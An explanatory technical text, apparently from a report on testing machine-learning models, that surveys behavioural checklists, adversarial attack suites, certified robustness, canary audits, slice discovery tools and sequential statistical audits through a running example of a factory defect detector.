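Many failures of language software can't be tested by turning up a setting, as blur and noise can. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for finding these failures, called CheckList. The tester draws a grid whose rows are capabilities the task requires, such as handling vocabulary, negation, names, typing errors and the order of events, and whose columns are three types of test. The tester then writes tests for as many cells as make sense for the task.

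The examples here come from tests of a 2019 Google service that classified text as positive, negative or neutral. A minimum functionality test is a batch of easy cases with known answers. To test negation, Ribeiro and colleagues wrote a template with gaps for a negation, a positive verb and a noun. A program filled the gaps from word lists to produce sentences such as "I didn't love the food." The service got 76.4% of them wrong.

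An invariance test changes a detail that shouldn't affect the model's answer. When the researchers swapped one place name for another in tweets about airlines, the service changed its judgement 20.8% of the time. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet shouldn't make its score more positive, but phrases like this noticeably raised the service's score in 34.6% of cases.

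Templates aren't a sample of what people write, so a model's failure rate on them may differ from its failure rate in use. Two research models were right on more than 91% of benchmark sentences containing a negation, yet failed simple negation templates. These failures showed that the models hadn't mastered negation, but to know how much that matters, someone would still have to count how often users write sentences like those in the templates.

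To find out whether the grid helps, Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. They split the participants into three equal groups and limited everyone to minimum functionality tests.

| | No help | List of capabilities | List and template tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written per person | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
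| Bugs rated 3 or more out of 5 for severity | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the gain came from the plain list of capabilities. The template tools multiplied the number of cases by about forty but added less than one serious bug per person. That comparison is shaky because each group had only six people. Participants also rated the severity of their own bugs, though an outsider's ratings gave nearly identical totals. In a separate five-hour session, the Microsoft team behind another commercial sentiment service came up with about 30 tests and found many previously unknown bugs in a product it had already tested extensively. CheckList's makers ran that session, and it had no comparison group.

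The models in these studies are long out of date, but the grid can be used for other tasks, including the factory's. Its rows could be types of defect. A minimum functionality test would show the detector an obvious gouge, an invariance test would rotate a photograph by two degrees, and a directional test would paste a scratch onto a good part and check that the defect score doesn't fall.

### How invariance tests avoid the need for labels

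A minimum functionality test needs someone to supply the right answers. An invariance test compares the model's answer on a changed input with its answer on the original, so it can use any input, including thousands of unlabelled production images. Hendrycks and Dietterich use the same idea in a companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, where a picture gradually slides, tilts or brightens and the tester counts how often the prediction changes between frames.

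The procedure is easy to automate. *Automated Testing of AI Models* (Haldar, Vijaykeerthy and Saha, 2021) describes AITEST, an IBM tool that tests a model through its ordinary interface. The user registers the address where the model receives inputs, uploads sample data, and picks the properties to test and their thresholds. AITEST then generates the altered inputs and lists which passed and which failed.

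Invariance results even put a limit on how far accuracy can drop. If a model changes its answer on a share d of images, then

accuracy on the changed images ≥ accuracy on the originals − d,

because an answer that was right and didn't change is still right. A detector that judges 97% of sharp images correctly, and changes its decision on 2% of them after blurring, must be right on at least 95% of the blurred versions.

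This guarantee is much weaker than it looks when defects are rare. If only 1% of parts are defective, a change in 1% of decisions could mean that every defective part has switched from "reject" to "accept", so the factory should count those switches separately. A detector that misses a crack in both the sharp and the blurred photograph also passes the test, as does one that accepts every part.

The tester must also know that the change doesn't affect the correct answer. For example, replacing a person's name in both of two duplicate questions keeps them duplicates, but replacing it in only one does not.

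### Attack suites

Fixed corruptions and checklists take no account of how the particular model works. An attack does, and looks for the worst input it can find within a permitted distance of the original. For an image x with correct label y, it tries to solve

maximise L(g(x + δ), y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here g(x + δ) is the list of the model's scores for the possible classes, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the scores move away from the right answer. The limit ε is the largest distance allowed. Under the most common distance measure, no pixel may change by more than ε, which is often 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly both before and after the attack.

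Searching for a model's failures can reveal far more of them than applying ordinary transformations. Haldar and colleagues tested a model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It scored 92.1% on the originals and at least 82.1% under each of 11 ordinary transformations, such as rotation, fog and blur. It scored 9%, no better than guessing, against a search that used only the model's outputs.

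A search can also miss errors that exist, so measured robust accuracy may be far higher than the true figure but is never lower. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly calculates the gradient (the direction in which small pixel changes raise the loss fastest), moves the image that way, and pulls it back if it has gone beyond ε. Croce and Hein (2020) describe two causes of failure in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. If the steps have a badly chosen fixed size, the search stalls. And if the model is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow.

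An engineer could cause the second problem, which researchers call gradient masking, by accident. Multiplying all of a model's scores by 100 changes none of its decisions, so the model is as easy to fool as before, but the attack may now fail.

Croce and Hein responded with AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks whose settings stay the same for every model. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that halve their step size when progress slows. One of these uses the usual loss, and the other uses a loss based on the ratio

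−(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z_y is the score of the correct class, z_other is the highest score of any other class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. With scores of 9, 5 and 1, and the first class correct, the ratio is −4/8, or −0.5. With scores of 900, 500 and 100 it is still −0.5, so rescaling no longer hides anything. (AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at one wrong class at a time.) The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help, so it needs no gradient at all. An image counts as a failure if any of the four succeeds.

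In tests with AutoAttack on 49 published models designed to resist attacks, robust accuracy was lower than published for all but one. It was lower by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. In the most striking case, a CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy against the attack with the usual loss and 0% against the attack with the new loss.

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack. Talluri (2026), reviewing the literature in *Auto-ART*, cites a later attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Some defences clean each input by running it through an image generator. These failed once attackers calculated the gradients correctly and accounted for the generator's randomness.

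The type of change a test allows matters as much as the strength of the attack. When Talluri tested leading CIFAR-10 models against several types of change, the models' worst result was 23.5 percentage points below their average.

### Where robust accuracy stands

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the 186 robust models on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a small and heavily studied dataset, the best model classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under attack at a perturbation limit of 8/255. The 30 ImageNet models average 46.69% accuracy under attack at half that limit. The newest models in the comparison date from 2024.

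Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary images. The ten most robust ImageNet models average 77.94% on unaltered images, while the best ordinary model reaches 91%. Some of that gap comes from differences in design, but robust ImageNet models still trail ordinary models of the same design by 8.5 percentage points on average. A factory that has confirmed that nobody can tamper with its camera would probably lose this accuracy for very little benefit.

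### Certified robustness

When an attack fails, the tester can't tell whether the image is safe or the attack was weak. Certified robustness methods remove that doubt by proving that no change below a certain size, the certified radius, can alter the model's answer on that image.

Randomised smoothing is a common way to obtain one. The system adds different random noise to thousands of copies of the image, classifies each copy and takes the majority answer. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, and at least a share p of noisy copies would receive the majority answer, that answer cannot change within a radius of

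R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.25, an image on which 96% of the copies agree gets a radius of about 0.44. If only 60% agree the radius shrinks to 0.06, and below 50% there is no guarantee. Since the tester estimates p from a sample, the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty.

Interval bound propagation instead calculates the range of values that each layer of the network could produce for any permitted input. Models certified this way can be less accurate. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, a CIFAR-10 model certified by a version of this method got 35.94% of unaltered images right, compared with 84.22% for one trained on adversarial examples. Talluri also mentions a study that found bugs in three established programs for checking robustness proofs.

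A certificate applies only to the kind of change it was issued for. Blurring a sharp edge alters the nearby pixels by far more than 8 steps out of 255, so a certificate for changes that small wouldn't support the factory's claim.

### Planting weak spots during training

Averages such as robust accuracy and the mean certified radius hide the weakest images, and the canary study tries to bring them out. It borrows from privacy research, where auditors plant records in the training data to measure how much a model gives away. Here the planted records, called canaries, are training images with deliberately wrong labels. The audit has four steps:

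1. Train a reference model on the original data, and use it to find images that a small change could push from their true class into the runner-up class.
2. Give those images the runner-up's label without altering the pictures, so that a photograph of a cat might now carry the label "dog". In the main experiments the researchers did this to 500 of 50,000 images.
3. Train a new model on the altered data, using the defence under audit, and keep the canaries whose wrong label the model has learned.
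4. Attack those canaries, searching within the permitted distance for a change that brings back the true label.

To choose the canaries, the researchers calculate

s(x) = m(x) − ε‖∇m(x)‖₁

for each training image. The margin m(x) is the gap between the scores of the true class and the runner-up, and the second term estimates how much the worst permitted change could shrink it. The images with the lowest values become canaries.

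The study sets three requirements for an audit of this kind. The first is severity, or how small a change is enough to cause a failure. The second is coverage, or how many of the canaries fail. The researchers keep these two separate because a single score would hide the difference between an audit that finds a few failures from tiny changes and one that finds many from larger changes. The third, the amount of computation, matters less and mainly helps to choose between audits that give similar evidence.

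For a model trained on adversarial examples, a conventional attack succeeded on 36.82% of the ordinary test images that the model had classified correctly. The canary attack restored the true label in 91.10% of cases, and in 61.13% it needed no more than half the permitted distance. With TRADES, another training method, the conventional attack had a similar success rate (38.65%), so average-case evaluation would have rated the two defences as nearly equal, but the canary attack succeeded in only 64.29% of cases.

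The gap between 37% and 91% exaggerates the problem, however. The researchers chose canaries that were easy to move, and the attack pushes the model towards the true label, which should be easier because a cat labelled "dog" still looks like a cat. Their control experiment supports this reading. They matched the canaries with 500 similar images that kept their true labels. The model still gave 23.80% of these the runner-up's label, and the attack restored the true label for 99.16% of that group, with smaller changes than the canaries needed. So the weak spots existed already, and planting canaries made them show up more often, with 67.40% of canaries taking the wrong label. The study is good evidence that averages hide weak images, but it doesn't measure how often an attacker would succeed against them.

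No canary attack succeeded within a certified radius, but the radii were much smaller around canaries than around regular images, averaging 0.061 compared with 0.449 under randomised smoothing. Under a version of interval bound propagation, about 4.6% of canaries had no guarantee at all. Some shrinkage is expected, because the certificate on a canary applies to a wrong label that the model may have learned only weakly. Even so, a customer who reads that a model has an average certified radius of 0.449 shouldn't assume that a particular image has a radius close to that.

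### Cost, access and blind spots

A perturbation suite needs little computing. All of ImageNet-C takes 75 passes over the images, and most of the effort goes into labelling the images and matching the severities to the site. A checklist mainly takes people's time, though testers can reuse it on every new version of the model. AutoAttack needs much more computing, with up to 1,900 gradient-based steps and 5,000 further queries for each image. Talluri's tool includes a screening measure, about 30 times faster than a standard attack, that can pick out the models worth attacking in full, but its inventors validated the measure only on one family of image networks. The canary audit requires training a model with canaries and an extra reference model. For a small network, each training run took about an hour and twenty minutes on a single high-end chip. For a large model, the cost could rule the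 method out.

Black-box access is enough for perturbation suites and checklists. Three of AutoAttack's four attacks need white-box access, and an auditor who can't get it will overestimate robustness. One well-known adversarially trained model had an accuracy of 53.10% under Square Attack, the black-box attack, but 44.04% under the full ensemble. Canaries require the most access, since the auditor needs the training data, the training procedure and permission to train again. The auditor also tests a sister model instead of the deployed one, so the result is better evidence about the training method than about the deployed system.

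Perturbation suites test only the kinds of damage their makers simulated. Checklists leave out capabilities nobody thought to write down, and Ribeiro and colleagues say theirs also doesn't cover wrong labels in the data or worst-case attacks. Attack suites, certificates and canaries cover only changes within the permitted distance, which usually excludes ordinary blur and bad lighting.

To test its claim about blur, the factory needs a small perturbation suite with several blur radii up to 1.2 pixels and labelled images of every type of defect. It also needs some invariance tests on unlabelled production images. It can leave out AutoAttack as long as its reason for excluding attackers holds.

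## How do tools find failure modes that nobody listed?

The factory's plan includes only tests that somebody thought of. If the detector also fails on parts that are still wet with coolant, and nobody thought of coolant, the detector could still pass every test. To find such failures, slice discovery searches labelled data for groups of inputs that the model handles badly. Adaptive testing creates or fetches new cases, using the failures found so far as a guide.

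### A weak slice behind a good average

Suppose the factory runs its detector on 1,000 labelled photographs and the detector judges 950 correctly, an accuracy of 95%. Forty of the photographs (4%) show wet parts, and the detector gets only 20 of those right because it mistakes droplets for pits. On the other 960 it makes 30 mistakes, an accuracy of 96.9%.

The wet parts account for 40% of the errors but barely affect overall accuracy. Even if the detector got every wet part wrong, accuracy would still be 93%. But if the dryer broke down and half of all parts arrived wet, accuracy would fall to about 73%.

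If the factory had recorded which parts were wet, anyone could have compared the two groups. Slice discovery is for cases where nobody knew what to record. It usually has four steps:

1. Run the model on labelled data and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Represent each input as a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that similar inputs get similar lists.
3. Group inputs that are both similar and wrongly handled.
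4. Describe each group in words, so that someone can act on it.

The data used to find failure modes should be separate from the training data. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) points out that deep learning models often fit their training data almost perfectly, which leaves few informative errors to group.

### Slice Finder: rules for tables

The second and fourth steps are easy when the data is already a table, because the columns describe each case and a rule about them describes a group. Slice Finder, which Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) present in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, searches for rules such as "machine = 3 and shift = night". For each rule it compares the model's average loss on the matching rows with its average loss on all the others. A significance test checks whether the difference could be due to chance, and an effect size measures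 whether it is large enough to matter:

φ = √2 × (L₁ − L₂) / √(v₁ + v₂),

where L₁ and L₂ are the average losses inside and outside the slice, and v₁ and v₂ are the variances of those losses. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a right answer as 0, the wet parts have an average loss of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. The other parts have 0.031 and 0.030. That gives φ ≈ 1.25, and by a common rule of thumb 0.8 is large and 1.3 very large.

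Slice Finder tries rules with one condition first. It keeps those that pass both tests and adds a second condition only to the rest. If all parts from machine 3 are a problem, the user sees that one rule instead of twenty narrower versions of it. If the wet parts all come from one washing station on the night shift, the station and the shift might not stand out separately, but the pair would. Slice Finder can also use a decision tree, but because a tree splits the data into separate branches, it finds at most one of two overlapping slices.

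Checking many rules produces false alarms. If each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, eight independent tests have a 34% chance of producing at least one. Slice Finder sets an error budget for the whole search. Each test uses part of the budget, and each statistically significant slice adds some back.

Chung and colleagues tried it on a model that predicts from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000. The model's average loss was 0.35 overall but 0.56 for people with doctorates, who made up about 400 of the 30,000 records. They also planted weak slices by flipping labels at random within chosen groups. The rule search recovered these slices more accurately than the decision tree, and both did better than ordinary clustering, which groups similar records without looking at the errors.

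But a rule can only use the table's columns. If no column records whether a part was wet, Slice Finder can find the slice of wet parts only through a related column, such as one for the washing station.

### Domino: groups of images

Photographs have no columns to search, so a tool needs another way to tell which ones are alike. Domino, a method from Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), uses models such as CLIP, which learned from pictures and their captions to give an image and a matching phrase similar vectors. It then assumes that every image belongs to one of several hidden groups, and adjusts the groups until they make the observed data as probable as possible. For an image with vector z, true label y and predicted label ŷ, the quantity to be made large is

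Σⱼ P(j) × P(z | j) × [P(y | j) × P(ŷ | j)]^γ,

where the sum runs over the groups j. P(j) is the share of images in group j, and the other terms measure how typical the image's vector, label and prediction are of that group. The exponent γ sets the balance between appearance and error. At γ = 0 the labels and predictions drop out, and wet parts may end up in the same group as shiny dry ones. A higher γ favours groups whose members share a type of error, such as good parts that the detector rejected. If γ is too high, the members may no longer look alike.

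To name a group, Domino averages the group's vectors and subtracts the average for the group's most common class. For the wet parts, this removes what they share with all good parts, ideally leaving something close to "wet". Domino then searches a prepared list of phrases for the one whose vector best matches the remainder.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 problems built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with a known weak slice. Domino found 36% of the slices, the best result in 2022 and about 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Its top-ranked phrase named the slice correctly in about 35% of cases. When the weakness came from a misleading cue, like the hooks in the pneumonia X-rays, Domino did worse than a simple baseline that only sorted images by true label and prediction.

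The choice of vectors also affects recovery, which was usually worse when the researchers took them from the model under test instead of CLIP or a similar outside model. The gap was much smaller for misleading cues, which would make sense because a model that relies on a cue must represent it somehow. *CASPER* (2026) describes a later method that uses the model's own vectors, but first passes them through a small trained layer that keeps the information relevant to the model's predictions. This requires white-box access, whereas Domino needs only the model's outputs and a set of labelled images.

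But slice discovery can't find a failure that isn't in the data. If the factory took all its labelled photographs in a dry month, no grouping method will find the problem with coolant.

### AdaTest: a person and a language model take turns

*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) addresses this limit for text. Its tool, AdaTest, divides the work between a language model, which can write hundreds of test cases quickly but gets many wrong, and a person, who writes slowly but can quickly tell whether a case is valid. The person starts with a few cases on a topic. The language model (GPT-3 in the experiments) is given about seven of them and writes 25 to 150 more. AdaTest runs these through the model under test and ranks the most likely failures first. The person reads only the top few, keeps the valid ones and sorts them into topics, and the next round starts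 from those.

A tester can start with cases that the model gets right. One participant, testing whether a commercial service could recognise negative reviews, began with "This is not good", which the service gave no chance of being positive. Its confidence that the review was positive rose to 0.28 for a suggestion about pizza and 0.6 for one about Thai escargot. It then rated "I didn't think the eggs were very good" as positive with a confidence of 0.94.

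In the first user study, ten people with a background in machine learning had eight minutes per task to find failures in that service or in a model that completes sentences. They found about five times as many per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. A participant found fewer with AdaTest in only one case, by a single test. In the second study, 24 people without technical training looked for acceptable political statements that a moderation model flagged as toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as with a simpler tool that showed the model's prediction as they typed.

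The tenfold figure probably overstates AdaTest's advantage a little, because participants always used the simpler tool first and so had some practice before using AdaTest. Both studies also counted individual failures rather than failure modes. Ribeiro and Lundberg removed near-duplicates, but a tool that searches near known failures will find many of the same kind. Still, their participants found many failures on topics where ready-made CheckList tests had found almost none. For example, the service correctly classified "I really liked this place" but rated "I really like this place" as neutral.

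A follow-up, *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023), added reusable prompts based on the strategies of experienced auditors, so that people could steer the search more directly.

### AdaVision: the same idea for images

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduces AdaVision, which tests models on images from a collection of five billion. The user types a topic such as "stop sign", and CLIP retrieves matching pictures. For some of these, the user marks the model's answer as right or wrong, or the picture as off topic. The next search combines the topic's vector with the vectors of up to three marked pictures, preferably failures, so the results move towards the kinds of picture the model tends to get wrong. GPT-3 also suggests new topics based on the ones that have produced the most failures.

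Forty participants each tested a vision model twice, for 15 to 20 minutes each time, once with the full tool and once with its adaptive features switched off. They found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool. Twelve participants found at least two failure modes with it, compared with one without it. They discovered, for example, that Google's commercial object detector missed stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow.

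Public collections probably contain few pictures of this factory's parts, and Gao and colleagues warn that CLIP may work poorly on specialised images. AdaVision needs only a large pool of images, so the factory could search its own unlabelled production photographs instead. An inspector would have to judge each result, and for some defects would have to find the physical part.

### ProbeLLM: search without a person

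*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on questions with checkable answers, without a person in the loop. A second language model writes the questions, using web search and small programs to work out the correct answers. A broad search moves to topics unlike those already covered, and a local search varies a question that has already produced failures.

To decide where to search next, ProbeLLM gives each earlier question a score of

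p + β × √(ln N / n),

where n is the number of follow-up questions it has led to, p is the share of those that the model failed, N is the number of follow-ups from the question one level up, and β sets how much to favour neglected areas. Suppose N is 12 and β is 1. A question with six failures in ten follow-ups scores 0.6 + 0.50 = 1.10, while one with a single failure in two scores 0.5 + 1.11 = 1.61. ProbeLLM continues from the second, because two follow-ups say little about its true failure rate.

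ProbeLLM then groups the failures using vectors, each computed from a question and a description of what went wrong. Vectors based only on the questions would group the failures by subject. Another language model then writes a summary of each group from a few typical failures and some borderline ones, each paired with a similar question that the tested model answered correctly. The pairs help show the limits of each failure. In one group, the tested model was asked to design databases. It correctly created a separate table for authors but also stored the author's name in the table of books, so the two tables could contradict each other.

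Huang and colleagues used ProbeLLM, an automated tool, to run 500 questions on each of 12 models, at less than ten cents a question. It produced 11 groups of failures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with two and four from existing benchmarks. The groups averaged only 11 to 14 failures in the four models with published group sizes, and between 32% and 51% of the failures in five models fitted no group. On Llama, ProbeLLM left 37% of failures ungrouped, compared with 61% and 77% for two earlier automated tools.

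The number of groups can vary between audits of the same model. ProbeLLM found five for GPT-5.2 in one comparison, but ten when either Claude or Llama wrote the questions. Groups can also share a cause, so 11 reported failure modes may not be 11 separate faults. *HiBug2* (2025), which presents a slice discovery tool for images, reports that fixing one slice also improved the model on slices that overlapped with it.

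Many tasks have no single correct answer to check against. *BehaviorBox* (2025) instead compares two language models and searches for kinds of text on which one does better than the other. This helps someone choose between the models, but it can't show whether either is good enough.

### When a convincing group is not a failure mode

Suppose a tool shows the factory eight photographs of parts with engraved serial numbers, all of which the detector misjudged. An engineer would probably conclude that engraving confuses the detector. But the 1,000 photographs might also include 200 engraved parts that the detector judged correctly. Its accuracy on all 208 would then be 96.2%, slightly better than average. The tool has selected only the errors from a group that causes the detector no unusual trouble. This can easily happen because the tool searches for groups with many errors.

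*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) measured how often people draw false conclusions of this kind. The researchers trained a model to recognise objects in everyday photographs. Fifteen computer science students then looked at groups of 20 images chosen by Domino, by a similar tool called PlaneSpot, or at random from the model's errors. For each group, the students described where they thought the model did badly. The researchers then collected up to 40 images that fitted each description, whether or not the model had got them right. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object.

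| Source of the images | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. PlaneSpot's groups looked just as coherent as Domino's, but the descriptions based on them were wrong about half the time. Across both tools, the number of images that fitted a description had almost no relation to whether it was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% overall. Three students examined each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the two tools' groups.

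The study is small, covering one model and two tools from 2022 and 2023. The researchers dropped 44 of the 180 descriptions because they couldn't find enough matching images. But the finding about coherence is a serious problem for slice discovery, because many earlier evaluations had counted a group as a success if people could describe it.

Gao and colleagues had run a similar check on Domino's automatic captions. They collected 50 new images for each topic and tested a strong image classifier on them. It failed on 28.5% of the images for AdaVision's topics and on 7% to 9% for Domino's, depending on how Domino wrote its captions. Domino's figures exclude captions that made no sense or missed the object in question, such as "a photo of setup by banana". These made up a third of the captions in one version and more than 60% in the other.

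Domino does much worse here than in the students' study, probably because the students wrote their own descriptions and their weaker model made more errors that could form real groups. AdaVision's users also had the advantage of seeing how the model did on new images while they were still refining a topic. If the model's answers for "parts with serial numbers" were mostly correct, they would drop that topic.

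Later methods try to build in a similar check. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) introduces a tool called SemSlicer in direct response to Johnson and colleagues. The user states a criterion in words, and SemSlicer tries to collect every example that meets it, including those the model got right. *GH-ESD* (2025), for tasks such as detecting individual objects in a picture, starts from a hypothesis and scores how strongly each object fits it. The hypothesis counts as a systematic weakness only if errors become more common as the fit gets stronger. In the factory example, wetness would count only if the model made more mistakes on very wet parts than on slightly damp ones.

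By contrast, *CB-SLICE* (2026) builds its groups from errors alone. It works only on models that first identify named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and base their answers on them. It matched or beat earlier methods at recovering known weak slices on every dataset, in one case by about 65 percentage points. This is good evidence that its groups identify real problems when such problems are known to exist. But without known slices to compare against, a user can't tell a group like the wet parts from one like the engraved parts.

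ProbeLLM's evaluation leaves the same question open. Five annotators picked out a failure that didn't belong to a group 93% of the time, and they rated the written summaries 4.3 out of 5 for faithfulness to the examples. These results measure coherence, but the evaluation didn't test how often the models failed new questions written from the summaries. The paper's mathematical argument doesn't answer the question either, because it treats a failure mode as confirmed once a local search finds one more failure nearby.

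Results from different papers are also hard to compare. *HiBug2* found no standard way to evaluate these methods and notes that people define and label the attributes of the same data very differently.

An auditor should therefore treat a discovered slice as a suggestion about what to test. The factory could write down the description "parts wet with coolant", photograph a new batch of wet parts without selecting for errors, and measure the detector's accuracy on all of them. Working out how many parts it needs takes statistics, and is harder when the auditor uses earlier results to choose cases or decide when to stop.

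## How many test cases does it take to fail or pass a model?

The factory can photograph a new batch of wet parts, but it still has to decide how many. If it fixes the number beforehand and picks the parts at random, a short calculation shows how many it needs. An auditor who lets early results guide the search, or who stops when the result looks clear, needs a different kind of test. It can fail a model after as few as four cases, but it takes many more to pass one.

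### When the number of cases is fixed in advance

A clean test doesn't mean that a model never fails. If the model fails on a share p of all inputs, it gets n randomly chosen cases right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% confidence bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, written for small medical trials, gives the solution:

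p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model passes all 100 test cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 2.95%, so it may still fail on about 3% of inputs. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same figure.

The factory claims that its detector misses at most 10% of defects. To support that claim for wet parts, the factory must test the detector on 29 defective wet parts with no misses, or on 46 with one miss. If 1% of wet parts are defective, the factory would have to inspect about 2,900 to find 29 defective ones, so it may be easier to keep a stock of known bad parts and wet them. The 29-part test is also hard to pass, because a detector that finds 95% of defects has only a 23% chance of finding all 29.

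Ruling out rare failures takes far more test cases. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a paper from a security company's research lab, applies this arithmetic to harmful answers from language models. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 clean cases, and by the same formula 0.1% takes about 3,000. A clean run of 520 prompts is weak evidence of whether a model fails on 0.1% of prompts or 0.05%, because such a run is 77% as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one.

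Checking many slices produces more false alarms, just as checking many rules does in Slice Finder. If 100 slices all just meet the acceptance criterion and each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, on average five of them will look like failure modes. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of slices. This gives each slice a risk of 0.05% and keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even if the slices overlap. However, it requires larger samples. If the factory applied the same correction to passes, each slice would need 73 defects without a miss instead of 29.

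### Why stopping and choosing at will break these tests

These calculations assume that the auditor looks at the results only once, after the planned number of cases. Consider a detector that finds exactly 90% of defects, just meeting the claim. An auditor who tests 14 defective parts and fails the detector if it misses four or more will wrongly fail it 4.4% of the time. If the auditor instead runs an ordinary 5% test after every part and stops at the first significant result, the chance of wrongly failing the detector reaches 7.6% by the fourteenth part and keeps rising as more parts are tested. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) explains that with most common tests, anyone who keeps checking the results as data come in will eventually reject a true hypothesis, which statisticians call "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

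Choosing test cases based on earlier results makes it unclear what the results measure. If the auditor sees two misses on wet parts and fetches twenty more wet parts, the overall failure rate describes neither the production line nor any group defined beforehand. Yet adaptive search is useful because it focuses on cases where failures seem likely. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) make a similar complaint about fairness tests in *Sequential fairness auditing with limited output access*. Most of these tests assume a fixed sample, although outside auditors often gather evidence query by query.

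### Two opposed hypotheses

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, test two opposing hypotheses instead of estimating the average. The evidence can count against either hypothesis.

The model's hypothesis is that no sufficiently large group of inputs scores below a threshold q:

V(S) ≥ q for every group S that makes up at least a share ε of all inputs,

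where V(S) is the model's average score on the group. In their experiments ε is 5%. The auditor's hypothesis is that the search will succeed, meaning that within a budget of m cases it will settle on groups that score below q and stay with such groups from then on. Enough evidence against the model's hypothesis fails the model, and enough evidence against the auditor's hypothesis passes it.

The two hypotheses can't both be true, because a search that settles on failing groups has found a failure mode. Both are false if, for example, the detector fails on wet parts but the search never gets near them. The audit can then correctly reject the auditor's hypothesis and pass a flawed model.

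A group can be any set of inputs, even one that nobody could describe, so the model's hypothesis is stricter than it looks. Suppose a classifier always gives the same answer to the same photograph and gets 1% of photographs wrong. Those errors and another 4% that it gets right form a group that makes up 5% of the inputs and scores only 80%. Few real classifiers would satisfy the hypothesis in full if q were 83%. In an audit, though, the auditor has to choose each group before seeing the model's score on the next case. That also guards against the mistake with the engraved parts, where a tool assembled a group from errors it had already seen.

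### How the evidence builds up

Zhou and colleagues use e-processes, running measures of evidence that stay valid however the auditor chooses the cases and whenever testing stops. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, compares such evidence to a gambler's winnings. The gambler bets against a hypothesis at odds that are fair if it is true, so large winnings are a reason to doubt it.

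In the simplest version, the auditor starts with 1 and multiplies it after each case by a likelihood ratio, which is how probable the result would be at some lower accuracy, divided by how probable it would be at q:

E = product over all cases of P(result if accuracy is q − δ) / P(result if accuracy is q).

Let q be 0.83 and δ be 0.20, so that the bet is on an accuracy of 0.63. A failure multiplies the evidence by 0.37/0.17, or about 2.18, and a success multiplies it by 0.63/0.83, or about 0.76. If the model's true accuracy on the chosen group is 83%, the average multiplier is

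0.17 × 2.18 + 0.83 × 0.76 ≈ 1,

so the auditor can expect to gain nothing. At a higher accuracy, the auditor loses on average. This is why the choice of group doesn't matter to the guarantee. If every large group scores at least 83%, then every bet is fair or worse, in whatever order the auditor makes them.

The auditor fails the model when the evidence reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted risk of a wrong verdict. For α = 0.05, the threshold is 20. A gambler who starts with 1 and plays a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, because otherwise the average fortune would exceed 1. This limit holds however long the audit runs, so the auditor can check the evidence after every test case.

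Four straight failures bring the evidence to 22.4, which is enough to fail the model. Seven failures in 15 cases are also enough, bringing it to about 25, but six in 15 bring it only to about 9. If the group's true accuracy is 63%, the auditor will need roughly 30 cases on average.

*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) points out that, for two simple hypotheses, this is Abraham Wald's sequential test from the 1940s without the lower limit at which his test accepts the hypothesis. Checking after every case can reduce the number of cases needed. In an example from Ramdas and Wang, the best test with a fixed number of tosses takes 280 to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, if each kind of error may occur 5% of the time. Wald's test needs about 138 tosses on average when the coin is fair and about 139 when it isn't.

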